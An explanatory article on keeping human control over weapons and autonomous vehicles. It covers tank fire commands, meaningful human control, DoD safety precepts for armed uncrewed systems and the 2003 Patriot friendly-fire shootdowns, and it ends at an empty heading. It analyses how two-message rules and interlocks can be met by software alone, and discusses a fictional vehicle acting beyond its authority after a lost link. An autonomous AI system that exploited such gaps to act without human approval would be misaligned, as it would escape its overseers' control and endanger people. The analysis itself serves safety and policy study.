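# Human control of weapons and autonomous vehicles: keeping readiness, command and actuation apart

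## Readiness, command, arming and actuation, and the idea of meaningful human control

Human control of weapons and autonomous vehicles means arranging a machine, and the people around it, so that a person decides when it uses force or moves. Engineers put safeties, switches and checks between an order and the physical act, while law and ethics deal with who is responsible for the result. Public debate grew in the early 2010s, when armed forces were considering weapons that could find and attack targets on their own. Much of that debate concerns the steps before a weapon fires or a vehicle moves, and who takes each one.

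### One gun, five functions

A tank crew goes through these steps aloud. *Fire Commands for the M1 Tank* (Kraemer, 1984), a set of training booklets from a US Army research institute, describes how the crew fires the main gun. The commander names the gunner, the ammunition and the target. The loader loads the round and calls "up". The gunner finds the target in his sight and calls "identified". The commander orders "fire" only after both calls, and the gunner answers "on the way" as he shoots.

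The commander learns from "Up" that the gun holds the round he asked for, but not whether the vehicle in the sight is an enemy or whether anyone should shoot at it. The exchange contains five separate functions, and each can be mistaken for the one below it in the table.

| Function | Question it answers | Who or what may perform it | What goes wrong if people confuse it with the next |
|---|---|---|---|
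| Readiness | Could the system act if told to? | A crew member, a sensor, a self-test | A working weapon becomes a reason to find something to shoot at |
| Targeting | What would it act against? | A person, recognition software, or both | A match with the target description stands in for an order to attack |
| Command | Should it act, now, against this? | A person, or a component entitled to give the order | The order alone takes the safeties off, so a mistaken order meets a live weapon |
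| Arming | Is one more signal enough? | A person at a switch, or a mechanism that waits for set conditions | Everyone treats the live weapon as already meant to fire, and a stray signal finishes the job |
| Actuation | Does the physical act happen? | A trigger, motor, brake or firing circuit | Nothing comes after it; the error is to take the shot as proof that somebody decided on it |

The functions need not occur in the order of the table's rows. On the tank, the commander picks the target before the loader reports, and the gun is armed before the order to fire. Functions can also share a signal. In Kraemer's booklets, "up" means that the gun is loaded, but tank crews commonly take it to mean also that the loader has taken the gun off safe, so one word reports both readiness and arming. This does little harm among trained people, because firing still requires an order. But if an engineer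 built a circuit with one signal for both, the gun could not be kept loaded and safe at the same time.

A driverless car has most of the same functions. A self-test checks its readiness, a person or another system gives the command to set off, and actuation is the movement of its steering and brakes. It has no targeting function, since it has a destination and obstacles but nothing to attack.

### Permission and trigger

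A check can permit the next step, which then waits for someone to take it, or it can trigger that step by itself. A permissive check is a necessary condition, meaning the gun fires *only if* the loader has called "up", while a triggering check is a sufficient condition, meaning the gun fires *if* the loader has called "up". The two designs may use the same sensor and wire.

Permissive and triggering designs differ when the check wrongly reports that the gun is ready. Suppose an automatic sensor replaces the loader's call, and it reports "up" while he is still standing in the path of the recoil. In a permissive design, the false report removes one safeguard, but the crew has until the order to fire to notice the error. In a triggering design, the report fires the gun, which recoils into him. A false "not ready" has the same effect in both designs: the gun does not fire. A permissive design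 therefore errs towards inaction, but it adds delay and needs someone there to give the order. Engineers often enforce permission with an interlock, a mechanism that blocks one step until a separate condition has been met.

Fire commands can separate readiness from firing. A commander who says "at my command" instead of "fire" has the gunner prepare everything and then wait for the order to fire. Current training separates the two further. According to an article on the U.S. Army's gunnery manual, *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025), a tank commander on the range first reports "REDCON ONE", meaning that the crew is set. The control tower then describes the targets and announces "weapons free", which permits fire at targets that nobody has positively identified as friendly. But the commander must still positively identify the threat before giving the order to fire. The article also advises trainers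 to wait before raising the targets so that the commander can take in the instructions, which leaves the crew ready and permitted to fire but without a target.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons sort systems by where a person stands in relation to this chain. With a person *in the loop*, the machine cannot attack until the person acts. With a person *on the loop*, also called supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. With a person *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can stop it.

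The tank has a rough equivalent of the middle case. For a machine gun, the commander can order "fire and adjust", after which the gunner corrects his own aim and keeps shooting until he has destroyed the target or hears an order to stop. If software replaced the gunner, the commander would be on the loop. When a commander says nothing, perhaps because he is distracted or overloaded, the weapon does not fire if he is in the loop, but the shooting continues if he is on it.

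According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from a US Department of Defense directive. It covers any system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The last thing a person must do is activate the system. After that, the choice of target and the command to attack it can both come from the machine. A weapon with a supervisor who can stop it still meets the definition, because it can proceed without the supervisor's intervention.

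Campaigners have used a different definition. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. A weapon may count as autonomous under the American definition but arguably not under this one, if its user understands it well and confines it narrowly enough in place and time to keep it under control.

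Having a person in the loop does not show that the person decides anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give several reasons. The person may be able to influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. They may lack information or options, for example if their only task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even a person with a real causal role may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do.

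A tank commander might have no view outside and, in place of the calls "up" and "identified", a green lamp, with orders to press a button when it lights. On the circuit diagram, the lamp only permits the shot, since nothing happens until he presses the button. In practice, the lamp would trigger the shot, and his finger would be one more component between the lamp and the gun. Inspecting the wiring would not reveal this, because whether the lamp permits or triggers the shot depends on what he can see, how long he has, and whether anyone would accept his refusal.

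### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate as a complaint about British policy. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, welcomed the government's assurance to Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but compared it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. It said that "only a small technical step" separated this from an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data, which would be entirely legal provided the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the law of war. With that step, the sensor report that used to inform a supervisor's decision would trigger the weapon directly.

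Ministers considered the policy unambiguous. In a Commons debate in June 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. He acknowledged that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but said that a person was always involved in setting the parameters. Article 36 had rejected that standard two months earlier. It pointed out that nobody imagines a weapon for which humans set no parameters, so requiring human involvement in setting them cannot be enough.

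It asked for control over each individual attack, and listed what this requires at a minimum:

- Information: the operator and the planners know the context of the target area, why a specific object has been proposed as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, at once and in the longer term.
- Action: a positive act by a human operator starts the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

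One attack may include several target objects, but on this account control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about target, setting and effects. Article 36 (2015) later told members of parliament that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

The list is fairly concrete, but people began using the phrase "meaningful human control" without it. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", and that listeners could no longer tell whether people were supposed to control whole weapon systems, the critical functions of an autonomous weapon, or single attacks. A commander who approves a weapon for service and then never sees it used has control over the weapon system but not over single attacks.

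### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. They began with "guidance control", the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility for ordinary human action. On that account, a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobe who sees every reason to go out and help a stranger but cannot do so fails the first requirement. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second, because the process responds to someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the people, the software and the weapon together as one such process, and derived a condition from each requirement.

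The *tracking* condition holds that the system must be "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. "Responsive" has a fairly exact sense, which they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the claim that children are present at the target, and let M be the method by which the user finds out. M tracks P if two conditionals hold:

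1. If P were false, M would not report P.
2. If P were true, M would report P.

Both concern what would happen in different circumstances, so a good record is not sufficient evidence. The paper cites an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well but turned out to be detecting snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have reported a husky in snow as a wolf. The system's behaviour would also have to change if the people's reasons changed, for example because the figures at the target turned out to be children.

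Under the *tracing* condition, at least one human who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. This person need not be the one who fires the weapon. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition. This leaves a gap in responsibility, even though everyone involved acted in good faith.

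The tank crew's procedure largely satisfies the tracking condition, because whether the gun fires depends on the commander's reasons. If he saw a red cross on the vehicle in the sight, he would not say "fire" and the gun would not fire. If the gun were instead wired to fire on the loader's "up", the shot would depend on the state of the breech, and the gun would fail tracking however reliable the loader was. It might still satisfy tracing if the engineer who wired it knew exactly what it would do and accepted the blame.

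Tracing depends more on the person. In Kraemer's example, a commander riding with his hatch open hears the gunner read out the range measured by the laser and orders him to measure again if the figure seems wrong. The commander knows enough about the ground and the instrument to doubt a number. If he had a fully automatic sight that picked targets correctly but whose failures he could not recognise, tracking might improve while tracing failed, unless a designer understood the sight and accepted responsibility for what it did.

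Under these conditions, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for that reason, has it under meaningful human control. Many readers will find this odd, but the authors accept it. They consider control necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. In this case, it means that a person is to blame for the war crime.

### Too vague, or the wrong word

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised the concept as subjective. They consider it closer to a philosophy of control than to a theory that anyone can act on. This criticism is partly right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no threshold for meeting the tracking condition. They leave open whose reasons count, which reasons, and how reliably the system must respond, and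 say the answers differ between a battlefield, a hospital and a road. Further work can settle some of this. For example, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, make the tracking condition more specific for cars that switch between human and automated driving. Even without a threshold, we can still use the test to reject the gun wired to the loader's call or the commander with the green lamp.

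Hepworth and colleagues argue that control is the wrong thing to ask for. They take it to mean direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, which they say assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people will micromanage them. Constant oversight needs a constant radio link, which an enemy will jam, and it loses the speed that makes armies want autonomy. Armies already have an alternative called mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines as "meaningful human command".

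Much of the disagreement is about the word "control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already considered the proposal that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures could be enough, with no operator involved at the moment of attack. They agreed that control can be remote in time and space, but doubted that procedure alone secures it, because the commander has to understand the weapon he is sending. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they say he must know the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in the particular place where it is used, whether the staff could shut it down at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Command based on that knowledge would satisfy both of their conditions. A real difference remains over who is accountable. Tracing requires at least one identifiable person, whereas Hepworth and colleagues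 locate accountability in the military unit as a whole. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not carry over to machines.

The paper's own illustration is fictional and involves no weapon. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle, which must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour at once, and the commander's approval arrives when it is already partway round. The paper presents this as disciplined initiative, the quality expected of a good subordinate under mission command. That is reasonable for an evacuation, since waiting might have killed the soldier. If the same rule applied to a weapon, the machine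 could exceed a limit on its authority whenever the link failed, and approval that arrived later could not undo a shot.

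## The US safety rules for armed uncrewed vehicles

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) addresses the problem of the lost link, along with many other ways an uncrewed weapon might fire by mistake. It covers uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, but not missiles, rockets or artillery. The Office of the Secretary of Defense asked for contributions, and six working groups drafted the guide, with members from the armed services, NASA, the standards institute NIST, private companies and academia. The journalist Sandra Erwin, in *No accidents*, described it as the Pentagon's first comprehensive safety guidelines for joint-service uncrewed vehicles.

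The rules are guidance. The engineers called them "precepts", meaning objectives that designers can meet in any way they choose. "Shall" and "should" indicate only how strongly the safety community feels about each precept. A programme office that departs from a precept should record its reasons and present them at the formal design reviews.

Six of the thirty precepts are for programme managers. One is to assess reused and off-the-shelf parts inside the new system, however well they worked in the old one. The guide illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. A software module left over from Ariane 4, which had no function in flight, failed while converting a number into a format too small to hold it. The guidance unit then sent the flight computer a diagnostic pattern reporting the unit's condition. The computer in effect treated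 this as an instruction and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Five operational precepts apply to the vehicle's users. Users should treat the vehicle as unsafe until they have verified that it is safe, check its state before giving it any task, and load or energise its weapons as late as possible. They also need proper training and enough information about the mission.

The other nineteen are design precepts, and they mostly make up for the missing crew. On a crewed vehicle, someone can see whether the gun mount's mechanical safety is on. An uncrewed vehicle with the same mount lacks that check unless engineers build a replacement. When the working groups compared their precepts with more than 115 existing policies, standards and guides, they found twelve that no department or service policy addressed. These included the precepts on valid commands, isolated power, uncommanded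 fire, aborts, common-cause failure and firing by two messages. Technical standards for fuzes and rocket motors already covered parts of some of the twelve.

### Commands, power and states

Under design safety precept 2 (DSP-2), a vehicle should obey only valid commands. A command is valid if it comes from an authorised entity (the guide's term for whoever or whatever may direct the vehicle), arrives exactly as sent, and is something the vehicle can carry out in its current mode. An order to arm a weapon during maintenance should therefore have no effect. The precept also addresses a fault found in testing, when the controller of one ground vehicle logged in to a second vehicle and drove it, although the second vehicle's controller had not handed it over.

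A valid order may not be sensible. An order to fire at an ambulance, for example, could pass all three tests. The guide gives the example of an operator who tells a vehicle to drive off a cliff. The vehicle complies if its designers defined that as a valid command. Designers should make the vehicle challenge orders that exceed its capabilities or break a safety protocol, but they have to anticipate those orders.

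DSP-4 keeps power away from weapons, rocket motors and bomb racks until as late as practical. Without power, an electrical short cannot ignite a missile's motor, and a defensive weapon cannot fire at a false target on its radar. Once the weapon has power, safety depends on DSP-6, which requires designers to prevent uncommanded fire. The final firing switch should have no other function, and each weapon should respond only to commands that carry its own identifier and report whether it is safe. Firing smoke grenades from a ground vehicle, for instance, should take several actions, so that pressing one button by accident does not launch them.

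DSP-7 governs changes of state. A vehicle should start up with its propulsion off and its weapons disabled. Each later change should be verifiable, and requiring an interlock to be satisfied first may be enough. The vehicle may skip verification when the new mode is safer than the old one. When it switches from training to operations, it must clear its memory, because false targets could otherwise remain in the weapon control system. Designers should also consider giving safety-critical commands an expiry time.

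Precept DSP-8 requires a means for an authorised entity to abort an operation and return the system to a safe state, "if possible". DSP-14 requires a vehicle that unexpectedly loses its command link to move to a "pre-determined and expected" state. This makes the vehicle's behaviour predictable but does not require the vehicle to stop or hold its fire, so a drone designed to finish its attack after losing the link could arguably comply.

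The guide's replacement, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), calls instead for a "preconfigured safe state". This is stronger only if "safe" means harmless, and the update gives conflicting definitions. Its glossary defines a safe state as one in which the system cannot harm people. Its main text, like the 2007 guide, defines it as a state of acceptable risk for the situation, and adds that "weapons armed" is a safe state when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". Under the main text's definition, an armed robot that loses its link during an attack may already be in a safe state.

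### An armed robot from power-on to firing

DSP-15, the precept that deals most directly with firing a weapon, requires at least two independent and unique messages in the proper sequence, each resulting from a separate action by the authorised entity. The Department of Defense marked it as also applying to crewed systems. The first message normally arms the weapon and the second fires it, so an order that only prepares a weapon should never be enough to release it. In 2003, a Patriot crew's order to ready its launchers was enough to release a weapon.

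Suppose that a tracked robot carries a machine gun and that its operator sits in a vehicle some distance behind. The precepts do not prescribe a design, but one that follows them might work like this:

| Change of state | Message or interlock that permits it | What still prevents a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Off to idle | A crew member turns the main switch, and the robot passes its start-up test (DSP-7) | The motors are off and the gun has no power |
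| Idle to driving | The operator's station logs in, and the robot confirms that no other station controls it (DSP-2) | The gun has no power |
| Driving to gun powered | The operator sends "power gun", and an interlock confirms that the robot is not in training or maintenance mode (DSP-4, DSP-7) | The safety blocks the firing circuit |
| Gun powered to armed | The operator turns a key, which sends "arm" with the gun's identifier (DSP-6, DSP-15) | The firing signal is missing |
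| Armed to firing | The operator presses a separate trigger, which sends "fire". Interlocks confirm that "arm" came first, that neither message has expired, and that the gun is not pointing at the robot itself (DSP-5, DSP-7, DSP-15) | Nothing |
| Any state to safe | The operator sends "abort", or the robot detects that it has lost the link (DSP-8, DSP-14) | The gun has no power, and the operator must repeat the earlier steps |

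In this design, the start-up test shows that the gun works, and passing it only allows the robot to enter the next state. If a stray "fire" message arrives while the robot is driving, the gun does not fire, because it has no power and no "arm" message came first. If jamming delays a genuine "fire" message for a minute, the message expires, so the robot does not shoot at whatever has since moved in front of the gun.

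The 2007 precepts leave the choice in the last row of the table to the designer. This robot disarms when it loses the link, but another could stay armed and wait for the signal to return. The update describes an awkward case. An aircraft has energised its weapons and received an order to fire just before its link fails, and it has standing instructions to return to base. If the link comes back, the aircraft and its weapons should revert to the planned or expected state. The example leaves open whether the aircraft should carry out the order to fire while the link is down.

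The interlocks in the table check whether the gun is aimed at the robot itself, but not what else it is aimed at. The 2007 guide lists firing on unintended targets among its main types of accident, separately from inadvertent firing, but none of its nineteen design precepts requires anyone to approve a target. DSP-13 requires the system to tell the authorised entity which *weapon* is about to fire. For the target, the guide relies on DSP-3, which requires designers to give the controller enough information to operate safely. If the operator mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, the robot will shoot it even if every step in the table works correctly.

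### What independence is worth

The requirement for two messages is only as good as their independence. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any real weapon. Suppose that each of two barriers fails once in every 1,000 occasions on which it is needed, where failing means letting a shot through that nobody intended. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is

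p² = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a shared power supply or a bug in the program that reads both messages. Engineers often write this share as β (beta). The chance of a joint failure is then the chance of the shared cause plus the chance that both barriers fail separately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1/10,000.

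The shared cause makes an accident about a hundred times as likely, even though each barrier alone is as reliable as before. A third barrier of the same kind would hardly help if the shared cause defeated it too, because the first term of the sum would not change. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the risk to about one in 91,000. To get a similar improvement without separating the barriers, the engineers would have to make each one ten times as reliable.

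DSP-10 therefore tells designers to minimise failures with a single or common cause. Methods in the 2021 Department of Defense update include storing safety data in more than one area of memory and comparing the copies before using them. The update also says the abort signal may need its own command pathway. It gives built-in safeguards priority over procedures because an uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to deal with problems the design does not prevent.

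Even with separate circuits, both messages still depend on the same operator, their most obvious common cause. Requiring two actions protects well against slips, since an operator is unlikely to both turn the key and press the trigger by accident, but it protects poorly against mistaken beliefs. An operator who is convinced that the vehicle ahead is hostile will do both deliberately, so the second message adds almost no protection beyond a moment to reconsider. A second person who examines the target separately would add more. The update gives an example in which a controller asks permission to fire on friendly forces and a human superior, who has identified them correctly, refuses.

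### Two safety features in a fuze

Munitions designers used independent safeguards long before there were armed robots. A fuze is the device that sets off a shell or bomb. The US standard for fuze design, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming and each released by a different physical condition. In an artillery shell, for example, the acceleration of firing can release one lock and the shell's spin another. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a jolt but doesn't spin, so the second lock keeps it from arming.

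The 2007 guide applies this method to uncrewed vehicles, recommending under DSP-6 that designers use "environmental forces" to enable safety features wherever possible. These forces have an advantage over messages because only a real launch produces both the acceleration and the spin, while a single faulty program can send both an "arm" and a "fire" message. But the fuze responds the same way regardless of who fired the shell or what they fired it at. Its locks keep the shell from arming during handling and transport, and by the time they open, someone has already decided to attack.

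The two-message rule applies earlier, while someone can still decide not to shoot. The update recommends that a weapon require two messages in sequence and also have at least two independent safety features, each of which prevents firing even if a command arrives.

### When the authorised entity is a machine

The precepts do not require a human operator, although the robot in the table had one. The 2007 guide defines an authorised entity as either an individual operator or a "control element", which may be a machine. The Department of Defense explained that, as systems became more autonomous, engineers could no longer assume that the controller would be human. Control might pass entirely to the vehicle, or to another uncrewed vehicle on the same network.

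Suppose a surveillance drone is the authorised entity for the armed robot. Its recognition software classifies a lorry as a rocket launcher, one routine sends "arm", and another sends "fire" a few milliseconds later. Both messages are valid and unique, they arrive in the right order, and each results from a separate action. If the two routines count as independent, the drone has complied with DSP-15, even though a sensor report triggered the weapon without any human decision. Both messages depend on the same classification, so an error in it makes both wrong. In the arithmetic above, the shared portion of such failures would be close to one, and the second message would add almost no protection.

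DSP-15 adds a condition that does not prevent this: "Both messages should not originate within the UMS launching platform." (UMS stands for unmanned system.) This may mean that neither message can come from the armed vehicle, or only that they cannot both come from it, in which case the vehicle could arm itself and wait for an outside signal to fire. Under either reading, the drone could send the outside messages, so no person is required.

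The engineers were writing rules to prevent accidents, and a weapon that does what its authorised controller orders has not malfunctioned. Whether that controller may be a computer is a question for policy. The guide does warn that, without direct human control, a weapon could strike a target that is no longer hostile, when a person would have noticed the change and held fire. But no design precept requires a person to send either message.

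### What the 2021 update changed

The update renumbers the precepts, with nine for programmes, twelve for operations and fifteen for design. It also splits the old authorised entity into two roles. The *command entity* is always a human, who can grant, withdraw or transfer authority over a vehicle. The *control entity* exercises that authority and can be a person or software, as the commander chooses. The vehicle must never override human control or refuse a human request to take back control. These rules put a person in charge of the vehicle but do not require a person to approve each shot.

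The two-message rule no longer has its own precept and now appears among the detailed considerations for preventing unintended fire and common-cause failure. Its "shall" has become "should", but that change alone means little because the update uses "should" for all its precepts. The rule is also more explicit. The arm and fire commands now each need their own verified message from a distinct action, and the vehicle should be able to tell which came first. But the messages still come from the control entity, so software can send both.

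Abort switches have similar protection. In one example, to prevent accidental use, the switch works only after an operator takes two independent actions in a fixed order. This makes sense for an aircraft that could crash after an accidental abort. On the ground robot, however, an accidental abort would do little harm, while a slow one could fail to stop a bad shot. The update notes this problem and calls for a common, efficient interface so that the operator can complete both actions in time.

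Much of the new material concerns machine learning. Engineers test a particular version of a system, so the results no longer apply if the system keeps learning afterwards. Two identical vehicles can also start to behave differently if one learns in the field. An operator should therefore be able to switch learning off, and new behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. A vehicle with learning disabled may still record what it would have changed, so that engineers can study it later. In one passage, the Department of Defense bars a vehicle from using any learned behaviour before validation, but in another it allows learning during a mission if the value of learning outweighs the risk of unvalidated decisions.

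The update introduces the "deterministic checkpoint" for software whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict. There, an operator or a simpler program reviews what the system plans to do, and can approve it or step in. Engineers can test the simpler program thoroughly because it always gives the same answer to the same input. For example, a stability check on a separate processor can reject a route that would roll a ground vehicle over, however the navigation software arrived at it. Such a check works well when engineers can state the limit as a number, but it is harder to write one that determines whether the people ahead are combatants.

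The update also adds the missing rules on targets. Autonomous functions should engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance, and that approval should expire after a period that suits the mission. Selecting people as targets requires senior-level review under the department's directive on autonomous weapons. Artificial intelligence must not control the firing systems. How much this last rule achieves is unclear, because recognition software could identify a target and pass the result to a conventional program that then sends "arm" and "fire". The AI would then determine when the gun fired without being connected to the firing circuit.

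Elsewhere, the update treats consent given in advance as human control. It describes a system as having a human in the loop if the operator approves important decisions before the machine acts on them, and approving a set of targets in advance counts. This operator may have approved only a list, whereas the tank commander in the previous section had a particular vehicle in the sight when he gave his order. Operational precept 8 allows a weapon to fire with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity if an operator has set or verified criteria such as a location, a time or an event. The update states a preference for human control of firing, and in its examples for target selection the operator approves each engagement. But another example treats the launch sequence as authorisation to fire. On that reading, an operator who sends out a robot at dawn with a list of targets could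 have consented to a shot at noon, if the approval had not expired. The update gives no figure for how long an approval should last.

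## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army has used the Patriot air defence system since 1984. It consists of radars, missile launchers and control vans that defend an area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In one of its two modes, it works on consent given in advance. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Before the second shootdown, an officer had ordered his units to prepare their launchers but did not mean them to fire.

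### Two modes, one of them borrowed

In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise the shot before the system launches a missile. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as hostile unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. The operator is therefore in the loop in the first mode and on the loop in the second.

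John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the company had adapted the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard the go-ahead, its computer controlled most of the battle. This was reasonable for a system designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly objects to hit and commanders would accept almost any risk.

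Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly fighters and returning bombers. Hawley calls its firing logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. In automatic mode, operators could do little except leave the whole engagement to the computer or stop it. When the Army first issued Patriot, it instructed units not to use this mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for a person to manage each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system.

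In 2003, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is a low error rate per sortie, about one in 20,500, but because there were only nine real targets, the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements. Hawley's 2017 essay describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements. His earlier army report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), more precisely counts nine missiles and two aircraft.

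### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on its crew's display appeared to be coming straight at them. They launched a missile and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, lists several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded query with a friendly reply, had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for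 a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story, reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. The Ministry of Defence estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley's 2007 report puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The crew could have questioned the symbol on the screen if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could have done little except believe it or ignore it.

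It is not certain which mode the battery was in. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode. But the Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. If so, having a person in the loop did not prevent the loss of the Tornado.

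Commanders responded by having units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley understood this as a way for commanders to take a second look before any launch.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The first two steps below follow Central Command's findings, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and the other three follow Hawley.

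1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command post, which also marked the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the supposed missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending.
3. The battalion's tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to be prepared to engage.
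4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush. The first available launcher fired.
5. There was no ballistic missile. As the interceptor neared the place where it should have been, its own seeker found one of the F/A-18s instead. It destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The accounts differ on the third step. According to the Post, Central Command found that the command post had ordered the launch of two missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley's version. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources. They told him that the order to bring the launchers up "cocked the gun", and that the missiles launched before the crew could check the target's speed. Since the order to get ready produced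 a launch, an official summary might have recorded it as an order to launch. Riggs also reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which made the sequence very hard to reconstruct.

A smaller disagreement concerns the track itself. Central Command believed the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, whereas Hawley describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar. In both accounts, the officer who gave the order saw a missile on his screen.

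### A readiness switch that became a trigger

With a hostile track on the screen, the same order to ready the launchers had different results in the two modes:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch, unless an operator stops it |

The tactical director gave an order that would have been harmless in the top row, but his batteries were in the bottom one. In automatic mode, a launch required two conditions, a track classified as hostile and a launcher in the ready state:

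launch = hostile track AND launcher ready.

A missile launches once the launchers are ready and the computer has classified a track as a threat, in either order, though neither condition is an order to fire. Before the Tornado was lost, crews normally had their launchers ready first, so the computer's classification triggered the launch. After commanders put the launchers on standby, the track came first, and switching the launchers to ready triggered the launch. The switch kept its old label, so an officer who had learned its old meaning could easily use it without realising that it could now launch a missile.

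The standby rule was a sensible improvisation that used the launchers' readiness state as an interlock. While the launchers stayed on standby, a false track could not cause a launch. But this interlock was also the last barrier to firing, so preparing a launcher meant removing it. A tank commander can have the gun prepared and then hold fire by saying "at my command". The tactical director had no equivalent unless the batteries first left automatic mode, and Hawley considers semi-automatic mode too slow and laborious to use against ballistic missiles.

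### Could the crew have stopped the missile?

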